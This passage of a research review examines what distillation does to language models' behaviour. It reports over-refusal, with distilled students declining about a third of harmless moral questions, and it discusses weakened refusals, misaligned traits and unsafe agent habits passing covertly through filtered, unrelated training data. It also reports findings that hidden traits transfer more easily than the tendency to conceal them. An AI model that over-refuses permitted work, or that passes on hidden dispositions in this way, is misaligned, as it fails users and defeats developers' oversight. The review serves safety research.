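| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 66.7 → 64.8 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 83.5 → 64.8 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
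| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 73.5 → 57.0 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 76.5 → 62.2 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

Every student was worse at recognising discrimination, by about 15 points on average. The average over all kinds of risk fell by only 2.2 points, because some students improved on other kinds. The 8-billion-weight Llama student, for example, recognised 85.1 per cent of infringements of people's rights, up from 51.0. Zhang and colleagues suggest that R1's text contained many Chinese examples, which made up for Llama's lack of Chinese pretraining. If so, part of the gain came from the student understanding the questions better.

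The average share of harmful replies fell from 5.6 to 3.1 per cent, although two Qwen models that had given none began to give a few. The percentages fit a set of 463 questions, in which case the two models gave six and four harmful replies. The manner of answering changed more. The benchmark also counts responsible replies, which give the user positive guidance. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model's share of responsible replies fell from 63.7 to 50.5 per cent, while the share of questions it declined fell by only 4.5 points.

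The team then fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 samples that mixed safety examples with reasoning. On average, the students recognised 83.1 per cent of the risks and declined 66.9 per cent of the risky questions, both higher than the starting models. Their scores fell by at most 3.1 points in mathematics and 4.1 in programming. Fine-tuning therefore restored the lost behaviour with fairly little loss in other skills, at least on this benchmark. But because the benchmark is made of risky questions, a model can score higher by refusing more, and the results cannot show whether it also refuses harmless questions.

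### Losses and gains in an English audit

Kini and colleagues did find over-refusal in their audit, which compared reasoning models with matching chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The figures below are average percentages for models distilled from a stronger reasoning teacher, including R1's smallest student.

| Behaviour | Chat models | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 10.5 |
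| Stereotyped replies, instructions that encourage bias in general | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Refusals to judge harmless moral questions | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5 | 8.2 |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Leaks of personal data, no examples given | 86.3 | 81.5 |
| Leaks after three examples of disclosing it | 96.5 | 49.7 |
| Leaks after three examples of refusing | 22.4 | 5.1 |

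In the moral questions, the model read a short description of someone's action and had to call it wrong or not wrong. The students declined almost a third of the time, and their accuracy fell from 59.1 to 52.5 per cent. In the privacy test, the prompt contained details such as the email addresses and credit card numbers of five people, followed by a request for one of those details. The students were safer than the chat models on this test in all three conditions.

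The rest of the audit doesn't fit a general rise in caution, although that would explain both results. The students declined questions about events they could not know about less often than before, and the share of attacks that failed on a set of adversarial prompts dropped from 80 to 20 per cent. Harmful replies had become rarer in the Chinese study, but its benchmark consists of risky questions rather than adversarial ones. The students seem to have lost some kinds of refusal while gaining others, which is possible because different kinds of refusal can be separate within a model.

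Kini and colleagues also tested a separate group of models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. These did much worse, scoring 41.9 per cent for toxicity and refusing 82.7 per cent of the harmless moral questions. DeepSeek also made the R1 students by fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so the gap between the groups must come from something else, such as the amount of data or the models involved. Knowing that a student was distilled is therefore not enough to predict what it will lose.

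### How a low loss can hide a missing behaviour

The training loss gives little warning of such changes because it is an average. Suppose that one training prompt in 10,000 tests a certain behaviour. The student's divergence from the teacher is 5 on those prompts and 0.01 on all the others. The average loss is

0.0001 × 5 + 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0105

The rare prompts add only 0.0005, which the student could offset by reducing its divergence elsewhere from 0.01 to 0.0095. Yet a divergence of 5 is close to total failure. If the teacher always opens with a refusal, a student with this divergence does so with probability e⁻⁵, or less than 1 per cent.

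If the divergence is 5 only at the first of 1,000 tokens, averaging over positions shrinks the contribution to 0.0000005.

The student can still learn rare behaviours. A behaviour found in one sample in 10,000 would appear in 80 of the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used, and each of those 80 would have a large effect on the weights because the divergence is so large. A hundred harmful examples were enough to undo most of Llama-2's refusals. But a low average loss is no evidence that the student has learned a rare behaviour.

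Kini and colleagues measured the divergence of R1's smallest student from a chat model of the same size, summed over each reply. It was 12 on questions about recent events, 27 on moral questions and 357 on prompts that invite toxic text. They treat high divergence as a warning sign, and the worst-behaved models in the audit did diverge most. For the distilled students, however, it is a misleading guide to which behaviour changed. Toxicity barely changed on average, while refusals of unanswerable questions fell by two thirds. A large divergence shows that the replies differ, which is almost inevitable when one model writes out its reasoning and the other does not. The chat model was also the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the student came from the mathematical version, so some of the divergence probably existed before distillation.

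### Three reasons for a missing behaviour

A student may lack a behaviour because the training prompts never called for it. The remedy is to add prompts that do. However, the prompts don't fully determine what a student learns, because training text can carry traits unrelated to its subject.

The teacher may also lack the behaviour. In that case, more prompts won't help, and imitating the teacher more closely makes the student worse. The developer needs a different teacher or has to filter this one's outputs.

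Finally, the starting model may have had the behaviour before training overwrote it. This can happen even if no sample contradicts the behaviour, because the same weights serve many purposes. Mixing examples of the behaviour into the training data may protect it.

Running the teacher and the starting model on the same test as the student helps to separate these causes. Zhang and colleagues also tested R1, and its scores can be calculated from their averages for the six students and for all seven models. R1 recognised about 71 per cent of the risks. The three largest starting models recognised 87 to 92 per cent and their students 82 to 83 per cent, so these students scored between their starting models and R1. They probably took over some of the teacher's weakness. The discrimination results are consistent with this. R1 gained 33.7 points on discrimination after safety training, so it can't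 have scored above 66.3 before, and all four of the larger starting models scored higher than that.

Refusal shows a different pattern. R1 declined about 68 per cent of the risky questions, more than any starting model or student. The students did not fully acquire this behaviour, perhaps because too few of the 800,000 samples called for it. R1's refusals were also not robust. Zhang and colleagues cite an English-language test by researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts.

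Overwriting is harder to establish for the R1 students because accounts differ about which models they started from. Zhang and colleagues list chat models, with "Instruct" in their names, as the starting point for all six. Yamaguchi and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B for two of them, names that normally refer to base models. If Yamaguchi and colleagues are right, those two students never had the chat models' refusals, so R1's text cannot have overwritten them. Comparing each student with the corresponding chat model would still help someone choose between the two, but it would not measure what distillation removed.

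### A refusal that depends on the opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues also studied how the 8-billion-parameter Llama student reaches a refusal. They chose 32 prompts that it sometimes complied with and sometimes refused, depending on its chain of thought. They split each chain into sentences and had the model rewrite the remainder ten times from each sentence break. For many of these prompts, the first sentence already determined whether the model would refuse.

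One prompt asked for instructions on identity theft with stolen credit cards. When the chain of thought opened with the model trying to figure out how someone might do this, the student complied in nearly all of 15 continuations, with an average score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). When it opened by noting that someone was asking how to do it, the student refused all 15 times. The two openings had a similar effect on R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13. Since the two students come from different model families, they may have learned the link between opening and compliance from R1, but Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test R1.

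One possible explanation is that the first opening presents the request as the model's own problem, so the model naturally goes on to solve it, while the second presents it as something another person wants, which leaves room for an objection. Either way, the later sentences mostly follow from the opening, even if the model seems to be weighing the request.

By contrast, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about written safety rules, and on similarly chosen prompts its outcome became certain only gradually over the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a student that imitates traces, instead of learning through reward what works, may end up with "the form of deliberation without its full function". They say this cautiously because gpt-oss-20b is also more than twice the size and had explicit safety training. They also chose prompts where the outcome depended on the reasoning,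 so the result doesn't describe every refusal.

A single reply from such a student depends mostly on which opening it happened to generate. A tester who finds a sensible discussion of the risks in the reasoning chain can't assume that this discussion produced the answer.

### Lessons in refusal that made students less safe

Refusal was at most a minor part of the R1 students' training. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made it the sole focus. They gave 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and trained three chat models on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages not included in the training. The table shows the percentage of test prompts that received an unsafe reply.

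| Student | Before training | After all of o1-mini's replies | After its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

O1-mini gave unsafe replies to only 3.1 per cent of the test prompts, so the teacher behaved safely, and the training prompts constantly required safe behaviour. The students' rates of unsafe replies still rose, by as much as 16.6 points. The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, while Llama's was not statistically significant. Larger models from the same three families, with 13, 12 and 14 billion weights, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

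The replies seem to be part of the reason. Another model classified 57 per cent of them as simple refusals and 33 per cent as borderline, such as a careful answer about a controversial period of history or a role-play that stops short of anything harmful. O1-mini can write such answers because it judges where to stop. The text used to train a student contains many examples of engaging with a dangerous subject, but not the judgement behind them. Yamaguchi and colleagues have a similar suspicion about imitated reasoning.

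When trained on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than at the start, and Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but it doesn't prove that the borderline replies were themselves harmful, since removing them also made the training set much smaller.

Some of the damage seems to come from training that overwrote abilities the students already had. All three became worse at school mathematics, with Llama falling from 70.4 to 62.6 per cent, and training only on simple refusals did not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the students magnified o1-mini's own occasional lapses, but the experiment doesn't test that separately.

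In a few languages, greater fluency accounts for part of the rise. Before training, 87 per cent of Qwen's replies in Swahili were nonsense or irrelevant, and these count as neither safe nor unsafe. Swahili was not among the training languages, but after training Qwen's replies in it were more coherent and more of them were unsafe. Qwen had seemed safer before training partly because it often could not answer.

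### Distilling safety on purpose

Other experiments show that safety can pass from teacher to student when the developer plans for it. In deliberative alignment, the teacher receives each request together with written safety rules, and writes out its reasoning and a reply. The developer filters out bad replies and trains the student on the remaining requests, reasoning and replies, without the rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven teachers, most of them themselves distilled from R1, and six small chat models as students. The training reduced the success rate of an automated attacker that kept rewording its requests from 68 to 18 per cent against Qwen2.5-7B, and from 88 to 68 per cent against Llama-3.2-1B.

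A larger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. A small teacher could also make the student less capable. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its general ability when trained on reasoning from the smallest model distilled from R1.

The new training also suppressed the old unsafe behaviour without removing it. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had drawn one unsafe reply got safe ones more than half the time. The replies tended to be unsafe when the student's internal state was closest to that of its starting model. Picking the reply for which the two states were least similar cut successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on average, depending on the test, but also lowered scores in mathematics and general knowledge by about a tenth.

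Further training can bring such behaviour back. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for safety that lasts. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned safety during pretraining, from web pages that its developers rewrote as safer text, refusals or educational articles. Models trained this way stay safe under later training but may be weak in other respects. SafeLM averaged 27.4 per cent on four general tests, compared with 48.0 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size.

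Shang and colleagues used on-policy distillation. At each position the loss is

Σᵥ S(v|h) · log [ S(v|h) / T(v|h) ]

where h now contains the student's own text. This is the KL divergence with the two models exchanged, and it heavily penalises a student for tokens that the teacher considers very unlikely. If the student continues harmfully with probability 0.5 and the teacher with probability 0.001, the loss is about 2.8, compared with 0.7 in the usual direction. Along with this loss, the student trained on ordinary instructions to protect its other abilities.

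The team then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics and measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after. The student and the comparison models in this table started from SmolLM2-1.7B, the ordinary counterpart of SafeLM.

| Source of safety | Before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary safety training | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| On-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8 | 15.8 |
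| Distillation from SafeLM's own replies | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| On-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2 | 5.2 |

Both the special teacher and the on-policy method were necessary. A test right after distillation would not have revealed this, because the student that imitated SafeLM's replies looked just as safe until the mathematics training. Shang and colleagues suggest that a safe teacher seldom writes the beginning of a harmful reply, so a student trained only on the teacher's text never learns how to recover from one. On-policy training corrects the student's own bad beginnings. But the two methods also use opposite directions of the KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change helped. The R1 students were trained on their teacher's text, the method that proved fragile here.

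The safety transferred only partly. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded 11.6 and 11.9 per cent of the time on Llama students with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which use a different tokenizer from SafeLM, compared with 18.7 and 16.7 per cent for students given ordinary safety training. With a cruder method of matching the two sets of tokens, the smaller student's rate was 23.6 per cent, worse than with no special teacher.

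A harder test is deliberate misuse, where the later training data includes harmful examples. When these made up 10 per cent of the data, attacks succeeded 51.0 per cent of the time against the distilled SmolLM2 student and 57.4 per cent of the time against the model given ordinary safety training. From 20 per cent upwards there was no clear difference between the two, while SafeLM itself stayed much safer. All these results come from a single teacher, because few models with safety pretraining exist.

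The method deals with each of the three causes of loss. The prompts cover safety, the teacher behaves safely, and the extra instruction data preserves the student's existing abilities. DeepSeek aimed to transfer reasoning, so the R1 students are weak evidence about what distillation can preserve when preservation is the goal.

### Confidence in student agents

Nobody seems to have tested whether a student agent keeps its teacher's calibration. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by calling tools. An estimate of its chance of success is calibrated if tasks given an 80 per cent chance succeed 80 per cent of the time. An operator might use such an estimate to decide when an agent should stop and ask for help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes what could go wrong if the operator then replaces the agent with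 a student. The student makes different mistakes, so it reaches situations the teacher seldom saw, and it may also fail in situations the teacher could have handled. If the teacher succeeds 80 per cent of the time from some point and the student 60 per cent, an estimator tuned on the teacher overestimates the student's chance of success by 20 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues call this the calibration-transfer gap, and found no study in the literature they reviewed that measured it over whole tasks carried out by a student. On-policy distillation might narrow the gap, since it trains the student on the situations it reaches itself, but this is also untested. Shang and colleagues leave open whether distilled safety survives later quantization or pruning, which many downloaded models go through.

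### Wang's list of losses and a statement to report them

Researchers have studied many of these losses separately. Wang collects them in a taxonomy of nine losses, and a good main score can hide each of them.

| Loss | What a student may no longer have |
|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | The teacher's uncertainty and its second choices |
| Representation and relations | Internal structure, such as which inputs the model treats as equivalent |
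| Capability boundary | Reliability on unusual or hostile inputs, or for particular groups |
| Privacy and memorisation | The teacher's level of protection against leaking training data |
| Calibration and abstention | Accurate confidence, and a sense of when not to answer |
| Process and on-policy stability | Self-checking, and recovery from its own errors |
| Grounding and provenance | Good choice of evidence and accurate citation |
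| Safety boundary | The line between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them |
| Long tail and diversity | Rare cases and minority patterns |

The audits of reasoning students mainly concern abstention and the two boundaries. The privacy gain differs in kind from Wang's because Kini and colleagues tested whether a model repeats personal details from its prompt, not whether it reveals training data, and a student could improve on one while getting worse on the other.

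Wang proposes that developers publish a Distillation Loss Statement with each student. The statement names the intended use, the main score, and the other capabilities that matter for that use. It describes how the developer tried to preserve those capabilities, which difficult cases the tests covered, what the student lost, and what nobody measured. It also explains why the remaining losses are acceptable and what users should conclude from them.

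For the 14-billion-weight Qwen student, the intended use might be mathematics tutoring for Chinese schools. Citing Zhang, Lei and colleagues, the developer would report in the statement that recognition of discrimination was 18.7 points lower than in the Qwen chat model, and that harmful replies had risen from none to 1.3 per cent. The developer would also have to disclose that the Chinese benchmark did not cover over-refusal, and then either argue that this is all acceptable in a tutor or repair the model first.

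Wang answers several objections besides those about low-risk uses and welcome changes. Some might say everybody already knows distillation loses something, but Wang sees this as a reason to name the important losses. Others might say measurement is expensive and laboratories would do it differently. The statement therefore specifies the questions but sets no thresholds, since a calibration gap that is harmless in a toy classifier may be unacceptable in a medical assistant. Developers who can see only a teacher's text might object that they can't account for everything. Wang agrees, but says they can still sample the teacher repeatedly, probe its refusals and report what they were unable to measure.

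The proposal defines loss as a difference from the teacher, which is not enough for the R1 students. If a student matched R1 perfectly, its developer would have no loss to report, even if the student recognised discrimination less well than the Qwen model it replaced. The statement would also need to compare the student with that starting model. It relies on the developer to list the capabilities that matter, so it would miss implicit behaviours, which nobody has thought to list.

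## Subliminal learning: traits carried by unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that reading a student model's training text can completely fail to predict its dispositions. They told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, although nothing in the lists referred to an animal. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, matters for copying because the trait passed reliably only when teacher and student had started as the same model. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

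### The owl experiment

The experimenters start with two identical copies of one model, a teacher and a student, and give the teacher a system prompt that states the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), who repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, told the teacher that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. The teacher then does an unrelated task. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the teacher receives the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and a request for up to ten more, each with at most three digits. Its answer begins 654, 823, 571. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student trains on the remaining requests and answers without seeing the system prompt. The experimenters then ask about its favourite animal in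 many different wordings.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a GPT-4.1 student trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60 per cent of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite did so 12 per cent of the time. This comparison is needed because training on thousands of number lists could by itself change a model's stated preferences.

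The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues then tested misaligned teachers, which give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teachers' lists, but the students still became misaligned. In the reasoning version, the researchers kept only chains of thought that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student again became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

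The filters might have missed some faint hint of the trait, so Cloud and colleagues looked for one. They asked language models to classify the data, but the models could not reliably detect the trait. Showing a model the examples in its prompt, instead of training it on them, did not reveal the trait either, and the researchers found nothing when they read many of the examples. They acknowledge that a favourite animal is a very simple trait and that complex ones may behave differently.

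### A theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work through a related one-step case in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, and a simplified version shows why the result holds.

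Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let L be a loss that is lower the more strongly a model has the trait. The teacher acquires the trait through one small step of size ε,

θ_T = θ₀ − εg,

where g is the gradient of L at θ₀. Now take any input x, such as a request for numbers. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output on x responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs on x have changed by about −εJg. The student is still at θ₀ and takes a step of size η to shrink half the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

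Δθ = −ηε JᵀJg,

which changes the trait loss by about

g · Δθ = −ηε ‖Jg‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the trait loss cannot rise. It stays the same only if Jg is zero, which means acquiring the trait did not change the teacher's outputs on x.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b. The weight a sets its preference for owls, and the sum a + b determines the numbers it writes. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. The student starts with the teacher's original weights, so its output is 0.1 too low. Gradient descent corrects this by raising a and b by 0.05 each. The student now matches the teacher's numbers exactly and has gained half of the teacher's added preference for owls. If a student of another design computed its numbers from b − a, gradient descent would raise b by 0.05 and lower a by 0.05 to make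 the same correction, which would weaken its preference for owls.

The proof assumes identical starting weights and a single tiny step, whereas real students take thousands of larger steps. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to many steps and found that the helpful term persists, but other terms appear as the weights drift and training examples interact. The theorem also gives only the direction of the change, not its size, so the change may be too small to notice. The theorem does not cover transfer between different models, so it does not show that such transfer is impossible.

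Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student from the same starting weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on inputs that were not digits. The student still learned to recognise digits. In similar experiments by Li and colleagues, the student did so only if it shared the teacher's starting weights.

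### Why transfer depends on the base model

Language models showed the same dependence. When trained on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a GPT-4.1 nano student picked up the teacher's favourite animal, but a student based on Qwen2.5 did not. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The abstract in *Nature* gives a slightly broader condition, that the teacher and student have the same "(or behaviourally matched)" base models.

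The theorem is about a change in weights, but in the main experiment only the teacher's prompt changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a link between the two in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt about loving cats affects the teacher much as adding a fixed vector to its activations would, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. Almost none of the trait passed on when they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

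This also suggests why the effect rarely transfers between different models. Adding Qwen's trait vectors to Qwen made it better at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the corresponding prompts, but adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Moving towards the trait therefore doesn't help an OLMo student trained on those numbers to predict them.

The signal that carries a preference for an animal through numbers seems to depend at least partly on accidental connections in the model's weights, which a model with a different history would not share. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. If the transfer relied on meaningful associations (such as cats with the number nine, because people say that cats have nine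 lives), the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

The mechanism is still in dispute. Hadley and Gultepe found the teacher's vector in students only when they had given the teacher its trait by adding a vector, not when they had used a prompt. Blank and colleagues mainly studied prompted teachers, but in different models.

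A skill can pass the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen3.6 teacher that was trained to count letters and then answered ordinary instructions. A student from the same base, trained on those answers, reached 59.8 per cent accuracy at counting letters in one set-up, 32.5 points above the untrained model. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 per cent, so it could learn the skill, but it did not learn it from Qwen's answers on other subjects.

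### How much of a weakened refusal passes on

Distillation on harmless requests alone can also weaken a student's refusal of harmful ones. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal in two chat models by subtracting some of the refusal direction from their activations. They had each weakened teacher answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained an unmodified copy of the same chat model on the answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model complied with.

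| Strength of suppression | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate),

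so that 0 means no transfer and 1 means that the student took on all of the damage. For Qwen at the strongest setting, τ is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Qwen students became less safe at every strength in the table. Llama students hardly changed until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, and then took on 25 to 32 per cent of the damage.

A loss of refusals is closer to a real safety failure than a taste for owls. A developer whose teacher has lost some refusals cannot protect a student built on the same base model just by keeping harmful requests out of the training set. However, König and colleagues removed only broken answers, not ones that sounded less cautious, so the students may have learned some of the change from the visible style. The sample of harmful requests was also small, and both models had about 7 billion weights.

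Distillation can transfer some of a teacher's behaviours better than others. In October 2026, Prasanna, Tay and Westover found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that hidden traits passed to students more readily than the tendency to conceal them.

### Training settings and tests that miss the trait

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million values, while the smallest adapter, of rank 1, has only 8,192. Feng and colleagues found that the smaller change can have the larger side effect. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with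 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. They tentatively suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that a general leaning towards cats may be a simpler way to fit the number lists than many separate adjustments.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at a middle LoRA rank and disappeared under full fine-tuning, and concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues later tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared. They also found that full fine-tuning passed on the trait, though it needed far more data.

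An auditor who changes the system prompt used in training, or asks only the obvious question, could miss most of a trait's effect on a student. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the most affected student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues report that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but included the teacher's animal in everyday answers such as short stories.

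### Moving to a new base

Subliminal learning depends on a shared base, which suggests that moving a model to a new base or architecture may lose dispositions, good or bad, that a copy on the same base would keep. This is an inference, because the experiments did not test migration. It also applies only to dispositions that the training text does not display, since a student on any base can learn to refuse by ordinary imitation if the text contains refusals. By this reasoning, the R1 students, which started from Qwen and Llama models, would have learned little from R1 beyond what its text showed.

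Later work shows that hidden traits can cross, so the inference is too strong if it rules this out entirely. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) distinguished between meanings of "the same model", using small models whose developers had varied the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data. They repeated the number experiment with many training settings and counted the students whose preference for the animal was stronger than that of every control student. The last column gives the median percentage-point rise in the probability of the animal's name among those students.

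| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is above chance in every row, but it is much weaker when the models differ. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training that also damaged the student's language, so ordinary distillation might produce less.

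Traits passed between different models much more easily when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer was direct, because the teacher gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability at each position, even in text that never mentions bears, and the student can copy that. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in a related experiment, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. A developer who can match probabilities may therefore carry over more of a model's dispositions to a new base than one who can only collect its replies.

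The most serious challenge to the inference comes from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026), because it involves a safety disposition and ordinary text. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B in opposite directions. In scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal only by risking harm to people, one version avoided the harm 56 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Both then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen trained students with other base models on the correct answers. Most of the difference between the teachers transferred to the students. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59 per cent of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and 31 per cent after learning from the other, while IBM's Granite-4.1-8B did so in 52 and 28 per cent.

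Much of the signal lay in about 2 per cent of the tokens, at points where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss cut the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, but the gap between the Qwen students fell only from 27.7 to 19.6. The effect persisted when another model paraphrased the answers. It varied with the pairing of teacher and student, and the Granite students hardly differed when Tang and Yen used Mistral teachers. The students showed no consistent difference in how often they refused harmful requests, but the teachers also refused at about the same rate, so this doesn't show that refusal fails to transfer.

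An agent's habits can pass through cleaned data too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained students on records of safe tasks after removing keywords related to the teacher's unsafe habit. The students still acquired the habit, which in one version was a tendency to try chmod (a command that changes who may use a file) before any alternative.

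Prose may carry traits between bases more easily than numbers do, because it has more room for faint traces of meaning that any competent model can pick up. Feng and colleagues explain similar experiments this way. Their teacher answered everyday instructions, and people and language models could often find the traces by reading the answers closely. If this explanation is right, a trait can reach a student through accidental patterns, which work mainly within one base, or through subtle differences in wording, which can also work across bases. A new base would block most of the first route but not the second. A developer who changes base therefore can't assume, without testing the student, that it has lost the teacher's bad dispositions or kept its good ones.

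### What a freshly initialised student leaves behind

A student that starts from random weights shares nothing with its teacher except the outputs it imitates. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous subject, but the usual methods only suppress the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used such a student to remove the knowledge for good.

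Lee and colleagues first showed that training a model to match the outputs of one that lacks a capability is not enough to remove that capability. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost the same outputs in both languages. The bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same rate as the English-only model.

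The result also held when ordinary unlearning had suppressed the teacher's Korean, or its multiplication and division. Fresh students copied the teacher's remaining abilities but took much longer than the teacher to recover the missing ones. The suppressed knowledge was still in the teacher's weights, but it no longer affected the outputs, so a fresh student could not learn it from them.

The same process could also discard a useful disposition. A student would not acquire a disposition that does not show in the teacher's outputs on the distillation data, even if the student matched those outputs perfectly. This too is an inference, since Lee and colleagues tested abilities, not dispositions. It is consistent with the results for SafeLM's students, which could imitate its safe replies closely without acquiring all of its resistance to later training.

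Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. Their student began from

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0, which keeps the old weights, to 1, which discards them. They then repaired the student by distillation. A higher α made suppressed knowledge harder to recover but required more training. For Korean, even an α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The repair was incomplete in a larger test on Gemma-2-2B, which lost almost 5 per cent on a general knowledge benchmark after relatively little distillation.

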